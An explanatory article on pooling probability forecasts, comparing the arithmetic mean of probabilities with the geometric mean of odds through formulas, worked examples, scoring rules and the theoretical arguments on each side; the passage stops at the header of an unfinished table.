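# Geometric mean of odds or arithmetic mean of probabilities: how the two averages perform on real forecasts

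## What do the two averages compute, and when do they differ?

A pooling rule combines several forecasters' probabilities for the same event into one. The most common rule is the arithmetic mean of probabilities, which adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of those odds, and converts the result back into a probability. Statisticians call the first rule "linear pooling" and the second "logarithmic pooling".

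Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a typical case. A meteorologist has to tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Three equally trustworthy weather models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 35%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 31%. The governor would probably make the same decision with either figure. But when forecasters disagree about something very unlikely, one average can be many times the other.

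### Odds, log odds and the two formulas

If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 20% to odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), and 1% to odds of 1 to 99. Odds start at zero and have no upper limit.

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50% and symmetric around it, so 10% has log odds of −2.20 and 90% has +2.20. The scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%, and this causes most of the difference between the two averages. Going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41 to the log odds. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% subtracts 2.30, although the probability falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

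For $n$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the arithmetic mean of probabilities is

$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

For the geometric mean of odds, convert each forecast to odds $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$, multiply the odds together, take the $n$-th root, and convert back:

$$O = (o_1 \cdot o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad p^* = \frac{O}{1+O}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the root into a division, so

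$$\ln O = \frac{\ln o_1 + \ln o_2 + \dots + \ln o_n}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is the plain average of the log odds, so "geometric mean of odds" and "average of log odds" name the same rule. Authors use the two terms interchangeably.

The rule has a third description, which doesn't use odds. Let $G$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that the event happens, and $H$ the geometric mean of the probabilities $1-p_i$ that it does not. Since $O = G/H$, the pooled probability is $p^* = G/(G+H)$, which is $G$ after the pair has been rescaled to sum to 1. Unless all the forecasters agree, $G$ and $H$ sum to less than 1 before rescaling. Using the geometric mean alone would therefore give the event probability $G$ if the question asks whether it will happen, but the higher probability $1-H$ if the question asks whether it will not. Some comparisons of pooling rules include the unrescaled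 $G$ under the name "geometric mean of probabilities", which is a different rule from the geometric mean of odds.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well combinations of language models forecast, groups these rules into one family. Each rule transforms the forecasts, averages the transformed values and undoes the transformation. Leaving the probabilities as they are gives the arithmetic mean, the log-odds transformation gives the geometric mean of odds, and the reciprocal $1/p$ gives the harmonic mean. For small probabilities, the harmonic mean is even lower than the geometric mean of odds, and few forecasters use it.

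Both of the main rules can be weighted to favour forecasters who deserve more trust or who made their forecasts more recently. Each forecaster gets a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and the pooled value is $\sum w_i p_i$ on the probability scale or $\sum w_i \ln o_i$ on the log-odds scale. Some forecasters also extremise the result, which means multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor above 1 to push the probability away from 50%.

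Unlike the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the geometric mean of odds has trouble with forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, because their log odds are infinite. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, unless someone else enters 100%. In that case the formula is undefined, and Peng and colleagues follow a convention that returns 0.5. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by limiting forecasts on yes/no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

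### Three examples by hand

Four forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90% have an arithmetic mean of 42.5%. Their odds are 1/9, 3/7, 2/3 and 9. The 1/9 and the 9 cancel, which leaves a product of 2/7, or about 0.286. The fourth root, 0.731, is the geometric mean of the odds, and it converts to a probability of 0.731/1.731, or 42.2%. Rescaling gives the same result. The geometric mean of the four probabilities is 32.2%, that of their complements is 44.1%, and 32.2/(32.2 + 44.1) is 42.2%. The forecasters disagree widely, but the two averages differ by only about 0.3 percentage points because the 10% and 90% forecasts are equally far from 50%.

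The next example uses smaller numbers. For Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez collected estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear war anywhere:

- 1.40%, from history: one war with nuclear weapons in the 74 years since their development.
- 2.21%, from a 2005 survey of experts by the US senator Richard Lugar, whose median respondent gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years.
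- 0.39%, from a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks, which asked about nuclear wars that kill at least a million people by 2100.
- 0.40%, from forecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc., who in 2018 gave a 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021.

The simple average is 1.10%, which Rodriguez reported with a note that formal Bayesian updating would have been better but would have taken too long. For the geometric mean of odds, the four odds are roughly 0.0142, 0.0226, 0.0039 and 0.0040. The fourth root of their product is 0.0084, which converts to a probability of 0.84%. The simple average is about a quarter of a percentage point higher, or 1.3 times as large. If the risk stayed constant and each year were independent of the others, 1.10% a year would mean a 42% chance of nuclear war within fifty years, and 0.84% a year would mean 34%.

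In the last example, one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. The odds are 1/9 and 1/999, and their geometric mean is the square root of 1/8991, or about 1/95, which corresponds to a probability of 1.04%. If the second forecaster gives 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.005%, while the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%.

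Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give a starker example. One expert reports 0.1% and the other 50%, so the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3%. They count this in favour of the geometric mean, provided that the expert who gives 0.1% has good grounds for it. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats the same sensitivity as a flaw. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so in a group of ten no single forecaster can move the arithmetic mean by more than ten percentage points, whereas log odds are unbounded and one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. Suppose nine forecasters give 10% and a tenth gives one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is 9.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. If the tenth forecaster switches to one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean stays at 9.0% and the geometric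 mean of odds falls to 0.9%. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on what the tenth forecaster knows.

### How large the gap gets for small probabilities

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the odds $p/(1-p)$ are nearly equal to $p$. The geometric mean of the odds is then close to the geometric mean of the probabilities.

Start with two estimates, $p$ and $kp$, so that one forecaster's number is $k$ times the other's. The arithmetic mean is $p(1+k)/2$. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{p \cdot kp} = p\sqrt{k}$. Dividing one by the other removes $p$:

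$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}} \approx \frac{1+k}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

So the ratio depends only on how many times larger one estimate is than the other, and the level of the risk drops out.

| Larger estimate ÷ smaller estimate | Arithmetic mean ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 50 |

When the two estimates differ by a factor of two, the two averages are nearly equal. Beyond a factor of a hundred or so, the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean is close to $\sqrt{k}/2$, because the arithmetic mean is about half the larger estimate while the geometric mean is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. For 10% and 0.1%, $k = 100$ and the exact ratio is 4.8. The small-probability approximation gives 5.05, which is slightly too high because 10% is not quite small enough.

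Panels have more than two members, and for them a different calculation is useful. Suppose the natural logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$; statisticians call such estimates lognormal. The geometric mean is then $e^m$. A standard result puts the arithmetic mean at $e^{m + s^2/2}$, so the ratio of the two is

$$e^{s^2/2}.$$

The ratio grows very fast with the spread, because the spread is squared inside an exponential. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2, so $s = 1.15$), the arithmetic mean is 1.9 times the geometric mean. At one full order of magnitude, $s = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and the ratio is about 14. With that spread, a panel whose geometric mean is 1 in 10,000 has an arithmetic mean of roughly 1 in 700.

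In a panel with a spread of one order of magnitude, about seven estimates in eight lie below the arithmetic mean, and the few highest estimates account for most of that mean. In small panels, the ratio between the two averages will often be well under 14, since these panels may include nobody from the far upper end. The formula also fails once the highest estimates come near 100%, because the bell curve continues past that limit on probabilities.

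For very likely events, all of this is reversed. Forecasts of 90% and 99.9% have an arithmetic mean of 94.95% and a geometric mean of odds of 98.96%, mirroring the 10% and 0.1% example. With two forecasts, the arithmetic mean is always closer to 50%, unless the forecasts agree or sum to 100%.

### The median

The usual third choice is the median, which is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the average of the middle two when their number is even. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts for its Community Prediction, and describes the result as responsive to big shifts of opinion but fairly insensitive to outliers. In the group of ten above, the median is 10% whatever the tenth forecaster says.

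Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the median also avoids a distortion that affects the arithmetic mean, and that the average of log odds arguably does too. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a forecaster whose true view is 2% can err upwards by up to 98 points but downwards by only two. Random error therefore tends to pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%.

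| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25%, 70% | 35% | 31% | 25% |
| 10%, 30%, 40%, 90% | 42.5% | 42.2% | 35% |
| 0.39%, 0.40%, 1.40%, 2.21% | 1.10% | 0.84% | 0.90% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 5.05% |
| 1%, 80%, 80% | 54% | 35% | 80% |

With only two forecasts, the median is the arithmetic mean, so it offers no extra protection against extreme forecasts. With many lognormal estimates, the median is close to the geometric mean, which is one reason the two often score alike on real data. The bottom row of the table shows that they don't always.

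### Scoring a forecast

To find out which rule works better, researchers take questions whose answers are now known, pool the old forecasts by each rule and score the results. A useful score has to depend on the pooled probability itself, because counting how often it fell on the right side of 50% is too crude. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that with two forecasts the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are always on the same side of 50%. Forecasts of 30% and 80%, for instance, pool to 55% by the arithmetic mean and 57% by the geometric mean of odds, and both count as a "yes". With three or more forecasts, the two averages can fall on opposite sides of 50%, as they do for 1%, 80% and 80% in the table.

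The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some authors, including Neyman, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different studies are not always comparable.

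The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 80% forecast scores $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ if it does not. Lower is again better, although Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so higher is better there. The log score has no upper limit, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. In Metaculus' example, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong.

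Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Not every score has this property. Suppose a forecaster earned points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome, and the question was whether a fair die will land on six. Reporting 5% would earn more on average than reporting the true 17%. Under the log score, reporting 17% does better on average than reporting either 5% or 30%.

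Here is how both scores treat the two ways of pooling 10% and 0.1%:

| Pooled forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event does not happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 5.05% | 0.0026 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.99 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.04% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.56 |

The geometric mean scores slightly better when the event does not happen and much worse when it does. Over a long run of questions with this same pair of forecasts, the arithmetic mean would have the better Brier score if the events happened more than about 3% of the time, and the better log score if they happened more than about 2.6% of the time. A run of twenty or thirty such questions could easily contain no events, and the geometric mean would then look better whatever the true rate was.

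Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise at every other level. In Neyman and Roughgarden's formal definition, the probability of the event, given that an expert reports $p$, is $p$. To measure calibration, Peng and colleagues sort forecasts into ten equal bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Forecasts are underconfident if they are too close to 50% to be calibrated, and overconfident if they are too far from it. Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

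### Where the choice matters

If every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the two averages differ by at most seven percentage points, and usually by much less. For two forecasts, 10% and 70% produce close to the largest gap, with an arithmetic mean of probabilities of 40% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 34%. A gap of that size would change few decisions, and a study needs a great many questions to detect its effect on a score.

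Below 1%, the gap between the two averages shrinks further in percentage points, but their ratio can become huge. The ratio is the relevant comparison for anyone who multiplies the probability by the amount at stake. Suppose an insurer wants to cover a loss of $1 billion, and one adviser puts the yearly chance at 1% and another at 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, for an expected loss of about $5 million a year. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 3,150, for an expected loss of about $320,000 a year.

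## Which average do the theoretical arguments favour?

In principle, someone who hears another person's forecast should treat it as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. This requires knowing how likely the forecaster was to give that number if the event was going to happen, and how likely if it was not. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, note that people often lack these figures and so need a simpler method. Philosophers and statisticians compare such methods partly by axioms, which are general conditions a sensible rule should meet, and partly by the goals each method serves. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey both approaches in *Opinion Pooling*. The geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean of probabilities each meet a well-known axiom that the other fails.

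### Updating before or after pooling

A panel of forecasters expecting news can pool its forecasts now and update the pooled number when the news arrives, or its members can update first and pool afterwards. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, use Albert Madansky's term "externally Bayesian" for a pooling rule that gives the same answer in either order.

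The condition assumes that the members agree on how strongly the news bears on the event. If the news is $L$ times as likely to arrive when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by $L$. For example, if $L = 4$, two forecasters at 20% and 50% (odds of 1/4 and 1) move to 50% and 80% (odds of 1 and 4).

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean of probabilities |
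|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast before the news | 33.3% | 35% |
| Pool first, then update | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Update first, then pool | 66.7% | 65% |

The geometric mean gives 66.7% both ways, because a factor common to all the odds comes out of the root unchanged:

$$\sqrt{L o_1 \cdot L o_2} = L\sqrt{o_1 o_2}.$$

With unequal weights $w_i$, the factor becomes $L^{\sum_i w_i}$, so the rule still works if the weights sum to 1.

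Genest (1984) proved a converse in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*. If the members share a likelihood for the data and certain regularity conditions hold, the only externally Bayesian rule is weighted geometric pooling with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Treating all members alike makes the weights equal, which gives the plain geometric mean.

*A theory of Bayesian groups*, by Dietrich, gives a more recent version of the theorem with explicit conditions. There must be more than two possible outcomes, including at least one that every member gives a non-zero probability. Small changes in the members' forecasts must never make the pooled forecast jump, and if every member considers all outcomes equally likely, the group must too. The rule must also handle both news that eliminates some outcomes and news that only shifts their probabilities. Dietrich points out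 that the result is false without this last requirement, because rules whose weights vary with the forecasts can also qualify.

The condition on the number of outcomes matters because a yes/no question has only two. On such a question, the median of an odd number of forecasts is also externally Bayesian, because multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change which forecast is in the middle. For example, forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70% have a median of 25%. News with $L = 3$ moves them to 25%, 50% and 87.5%, and the new median is 50%, the same as updating the old median directly. So for the questions that forecasting platforms mostly ask, external Bayesianity counts against the arithmetic mean but doesn't single out the geometric mean of odds.

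Dietrich calls the arithmetic mean's failure to follow Bayes' rule "a death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for anyone who wants groups to be Bayesian. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015) give one reason to want this by showing that a bookmaker can offer a group that doesn't update by Bayes' rule a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But the geometric mean of odds follows Bayes' rule only when every member receives the new evidence. Suppose two forecasters both say 50%, and one of them privately learns something that justifies 90%. A Bayesian group should move to 90%, but the geometric mean moves only to 75%. Dietrich proves that such private evidence requires multiplying the members' odds without taking a root, and that no rule can handle both public and private evidence correctly when the evidence lies outside the events to which the group assigns probabilities. Romeijn's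 *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (2020) starts from the fact that arithmetic pooling can also represent a Bayesian update on other people's opinions.

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen goes further and considers external Bayesianity undesirable in a rule that always gives forecasters equal weight. News about the event is also news about the forecasters, because those who thought that news more likely deserve more trust afterwards.

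In the example of 20% and 50%, suppose the news has an 80% chance of arriving if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it is not, which keeps $L$ at 4. The first forecaster then gave the news a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$, and the second gave it 50%. If the two started with equal weights, their weights should now be in the ratio 32 to 50, or 39% and 61%. With these weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts, 50% and 80%, is 68.3%. Updating the pooled 35% gives the same result, so the arithmetic mean passes the test once the weights are adjusted for credibility. The geometric mean of odds now fails it, because the new weights give 70.0%, while updating the pooled forecast gave 66.7%.

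Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, agreed that evidence about the forecasters should change their weights, but replied that pooling a set of forecasts doesn't provide such evidence. Mennen answered that the news provides it. Mennen's argument is stronger, although the exact formula for the new weights assumes that one forecaster has the right model and the other doesn't. Sevilla considers external Bayesianity a weaker argument than the scores of real forecasts.

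### Probabilities that should add up

Mennen's main argument against the geometric mean of odds starts with three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

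The experts' odds for A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The cube root of their product is 0.481, which converts to a probability of 32.5%, and by symmetry B and C get the same probability. The three pooled probabilities sum to 97.4%, although one of the events is certain to happen. Pooling the experts' probabilities for "A or B" in the same way gives 67.5%, but the separate figures for A and B sum to 65%. Arithmetic means of the probabilities avoid both inconsistencies, because the sum of the averages always equals the average of the sums.

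Readers of the essay suggested rescaling the three numbers to sum to 1, which gives a third each. They argued that the pooler knows exactly one event must happen and should adjust the three averages to fit. Mennen replied, in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, that the probability of A then depends on which other questions the experts are asked. The pooled answer is 32.5% if they are asked only about A, but 33.3% if they are also asked about B and C.

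Worse, splitting "not A" into B and C can raise the pooled probability of A but never lower it, because the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for "not A" is at least as large as the sum of their geometric means for B and C. Anyone who knows in advance that asking more questions can only raise a probability should already have raised it.

In this example the discrepancy is under one percentage point, but with small probabilities it can be large. Suppose two epidemiologists agree that the chance of a new pandemic next year is 10.1%. The first puts 10% on influenza and 0.1% on a coronavirus, and the second puts 0.1% on influenza and 10% on a coronavirus. Assume that these are the only candidates and that at most one pandemic can start. The geometric mean of odds gives each virus 1.04%, for a total of 2.1%. The geometric means of the probabilities are 1% for influenza, 1% for a coronavirus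 and 89.9% for no pandemic, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the two viruses a total of only 2.2%. But if the epidemiologists are asked only whether there will be a pandemic, both say 10.1%, and their geometric mean of odds is also 10.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each virus and 10.1% for the total.

Statisticians call the requirement behind this argument "marginalisation". It means that pooling detailed forecasts and then adding up the probabilities of the outcomes should give the same result as adding first and pooling afterwards. Aczél and Wagner showed in 1980 that, with more than two outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that preserve unanimous forecasts and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Together with Genest's theorem, this means that a panel can have both marginalisation and external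 Bayesianity only if it gives all the weight to one forecaster.

Not everyone accepts the requirement. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that marginalisation is a flawed concept. Sevilla at first conceded that Mennen's example counted against the geometric mean, then withdrew the concession, arguing that lumping outcomes together is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning.

An example from Pettigrew and Weisberg helps to explain the doubt. Two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin: 1/3 each for heads-heads and tails-tails, and 1/6 each for heads-tails and tails-heads. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails.

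| | Heads-heads | Heads-tails | Tails-heads | Tails-tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between them, the two people have seen that the result is heads-tails. The geometric mean over all four sequences gives this answer and the arithmetic mean doesn't, because the geometric mean assigns zero to every sequence that either person has ruled out. If someone had asked only for the probability of heads-tails, both people would have said 1/3 and both rules would have returned 1/3. It is reasonable here for the answer to change when the two people report on the other sequences too, because we can tell from those reports what each of them saw.

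Likewise, if the first epidemiologist has strong evidence against a coronavirus pandemic and the second has equally strong evidence against influenza, a total near 2.2% could be sensible. But if each only has a favourite theory, a total far below the 10.1% they agree on is hard to defend. Additivity is therefore a good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean when the disagreement doesn't reflect evidence that the pooler can combine.

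### If exactly one estimate is right

The best case for the arithmetic mean is a derivation from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose there are $n$ estimates, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and exactly one of them comes from the correct model. Nobody knows which, so each has probability $1/n$ of being the one. If model $i$ is correct, the event has probability $p_i$. Adding up the ways in which the event can happen gives

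$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{model } i \text{ is correct}) \cdot P(\text{event} \mid \text{model } i \text{ is correct}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, p_i,$$

which is the arithmetic mean. If some models are more credible than others, their probabilities of being correct replace the $1/n$ and the result is a weighted arithmetic mean.

If the models gave their hurricane forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70% in 300 situations, and each model was correct in a different 100 of them, hurricanes would hit in about 10 + 25 + 70 = 105 of the 300, or 35%. A forecaster who used the geometric mean of odds would say 31% every time, which is too low. Tammet and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous claim about "Cambridge" that is 30% likely to be true if the speaker means the city in England and 80% likely if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely,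 the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

When the pooled forecast is a mixture of models, the weights also have to be updated as evidence arrives about which model is correct. Suppose one model gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and the other gives it 0.1%. With equal weights, the pooled risk for the first year is 5.05%. If the institution survives for ten years, the first model's weight falls to about 26% and the second's rises to about 74%, because survival was much more likely under the second model. The pooled risk for the eleventh year is then 2.7% rather than 5.05%.

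The derivation needs two assumptions. Once the correct estimate is known, the others must add no information about the event, and it must be impossible to tell from the numbers which estimate is correct. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which the second assumption fails. The true probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts up and down until the question resolves. Each expert sees the true probability once, at a random moment, and reports it. All the experts are calibrated, and the one who looked last knows everything the others know, so a pooler who could identify that expert would copy that forecast and ignore the rest.

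One forecaster is right and nobody knows which, but a mixture should give extra weight to extreme forecasts because they are more likely to be recent. The probability has had more time to move away from 50% by the later moments. In the simulation, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its lead grew when the probability moved around more, though this doesn't show that averaging log odds is exactly right here. Mennen, who had written that no conditions make averaging log odds correct, initially thought that the experts in this model were overconfident, then accepted that they were not.

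Sevilla accepts the mixture argument for some kinds of forecast. When experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions and don't allow for those assumptions being wrong, he would average their probabilities. When they give all-things-considered judgements, he leans towards the geometric mean of odds. He relates this to the contrast between "hedgehogs", who see everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. A fox has already averaged over the competing models. Two foxes can still disagree, but it makes little sense to suppose that one is right and the other has nothing to add.

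The distinction seems sound for the hedgehogs. For the foxes, it removes the argument for the arithmetic mean but supplies none for the geometric mean, and Sevilla himself expressed low confidence in that half of the distinction. It can also be hard to tell which kind of forecast one has. The philosopher Toby Ord, who often uses the mixture assumption in his own thinking, points out that scientific experts will run a calculation, get a tiny number and report it as their probability, with no allowance for a mistake in the model. Such a number looks like a considered judgement but is the output of a single model.

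### Scoring rules and pooling rules

Another argument connects the choice of average to the scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each proper scoring rule has a natural corresponding pooling rule. The Brier score corresponds to the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and the log score corresponds to the geometric mean of odds.

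Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If you toss a coin to choose which forecast to copy, your expected Brier loss is $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$ if the event happens and $(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13$ if it does not. Forecasting the arithmetic mean, 30%, does better in both cases, with losses of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

| | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
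|---|---|---|
| Brier score, copy a random expert | 0.530 | 0.130 |
| Brier score, say 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Log score, copy a random expert | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Log score, say 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 30%, the arithmetic mean, saves 0.04 compared with copying a random expert, whether or not the event happens. A higher forecast would save more if the event happens and less if it doesn't, and a lower one would do the opposite, so 30% gives the largest saving you can guarantee. Under the log score, the same reasoning favours 25%, the probability from the geometric mean of odds, which saves 0.11 in either case. Each guarantee depends on using the average that matches the score. For example, a forecast of 25% has a Brier loss of 0.5625 if the event happens, which is worse than copying a random expert would do on average.

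The two averages emerge from a short calculation. For the saving to be equal in both cases, the gap between your loss if the event happens and your loss if it doesn't must equal the average of the experts' gaps. For a forecast $x$, these gaps are

$$\text{Brier: } (1-x)^2 - x^2 = 1 - 2x, \qquad \text{log: } -\ln x + \ln(1-x) = -\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The gap between a forecast's penalty if the event happens and its penalty if it doesn't is a linear function of the probability under the Brier score, and minus the log odds under the log score. Averaging the gaps therefore means averaging the probabilities under the Brier score and the log odds under the log score.

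Neyman and Roughgarden also describe this as a business. A client pays you by some scoring rule, and you hire experts and pay each by the same rule in proportion to their weight. The matching pooling rule maximises your guaranteed profit, and that profit is the same whatever happens. The matching rule also helps when the weights must be learned from experience, because it makes the score a concave function of the weights, with no false peaks where a search could get stuck. For bounded scores, adjusting the weights a little after each question therefore brings the average score per question close to that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

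The theorem doesn't show that people should use the arithmetic mean for the Brier score and the geometric mean for the log score. Its benchmark is copying a random expert, which is a weak benchmark, and it maximises the saving in the worse of two outcomes regardless of how likely each outcome is. Both scores are proper, so if the true probability given the experts' reports is 25%, then 25% is the best forecast under the Brier score too, even though that forecast loses the theorem's guarantee.

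Neyman concludes more modestly that the same judgement should guide the choice of score and the choice of average. On this view, someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has a reason to use both the log score and the geometric mean of odds, while someone who would round both figures to zero might as well use the Brier score and the arithmetic mean. Neyman still expected the geometric mean to do better on real data under either score.

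### What the forecasts rest on

Ord's card example shows that the forecasts alone may not be enough to determine the right combined probability. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and separately write down a 50% probability that C will win. Either of them would have written 0% if holding the king, so C must have it and is certain to win, but both averages give 50%.

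If A had the king, A would have written 0%. So A doesn't have it, and by the same reasoning neither does B. C must have the king and is certain to win, but the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median all return 50%, as must any rule that stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. In another setting, 50% might be the correct forecast given the same two reports, so no formula that uses only the two numbers can be right in both.

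Sevilla later pointed to a condition from Neyman that rules out cases like this one. It requires each additional forecast to be worth less than the one before. The card example violates it, because A's report raises C's chance from a third to a half, and B's then raises it to certainty. Sevilla considers the condition reasonable and often met in practice.

Another way to resolve the example, similar to the case of the two coin tosses, is for A and B to report probabilities for complete deals instead of for C's victory alone. Suppose A has the jack and B has the queen. A gives 50% to each of the two deals in which A has the jack, and B gives 50% to each of the two in which B has the queen. Only one deal, in which C has the king, has a non-zero probability from both, so the rescaled geometric mean gives it 100%.

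The philosophers Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart have used results of this type to defend geometric pooling. Pettigrew and Weisberg are unconvinced. They prove that the harmonic mean, suitably rescaled, recovers the combined evidence just as well, and so does a rule that depends only on which outcomes the other person has ruled out. It would also be easier for someone to say "I have the jack" than to report a probability for every possible deal.

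They find a better argument in cases where people share their views about an unknown rate. Suppose two people start with the same opinion about how often a coin lands heads. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together, they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. The arithmetic mean of their two probability distributions has humps near 30% and 70% and gives little weight to the middle, where the combined evidence points. The geometric mean has one hump, at 50%, and is the same distribution that someone with their starting opinion would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. It therefore has the right centre but reflects only half as much evidence as the two people have together.

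Multiplying the distributions without taking a root would use all the evidence, but would count it repeatedly if the same people pooled more than once. Suppose two people each toss a coin once and pool their distributions, then toss and pool again. One gets heads and then tails, and the other gets tails twice. Multiplication counts the first round's tosses double, so they end up with two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. The geometric mean keeps the proportion at one in four.

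For forecasts of single events, though, the same result supports the arithmetic mean. Suppose the two people start with all rates equally likely, then see 12 and 18 heads in 20 tosses each. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 59.1% and 86.4%. Pooling their distributions for the coin's rate geometrically gives a 72.7% probability of heads, which is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this happens whenever the samples are equal in size and the starting opinion is a beta distribution. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the two forecasts gives 75.2%, and someone who had seen all 40 tosses would say 73.8%. So the choice between the averages also depends on whether people pool their views about the underlying rate or their probabilities for the event. Pettigrew and Weisberg's overall verdict on geometric pooling is "a mixed bag".

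Tammet and colleagues, writing in August 2026, take the question back to plain yes/no forecasts. For each of a dozen or so rules, they look for a situation in which the rule gives exactly the right probability. They specify how two reports and an outcome come about, derive the correct answer and check it by simulation. Four of their situations bear on the choice between the two averages:

| How the two reports come about | Rule that gives the correct probability |
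|---|---|
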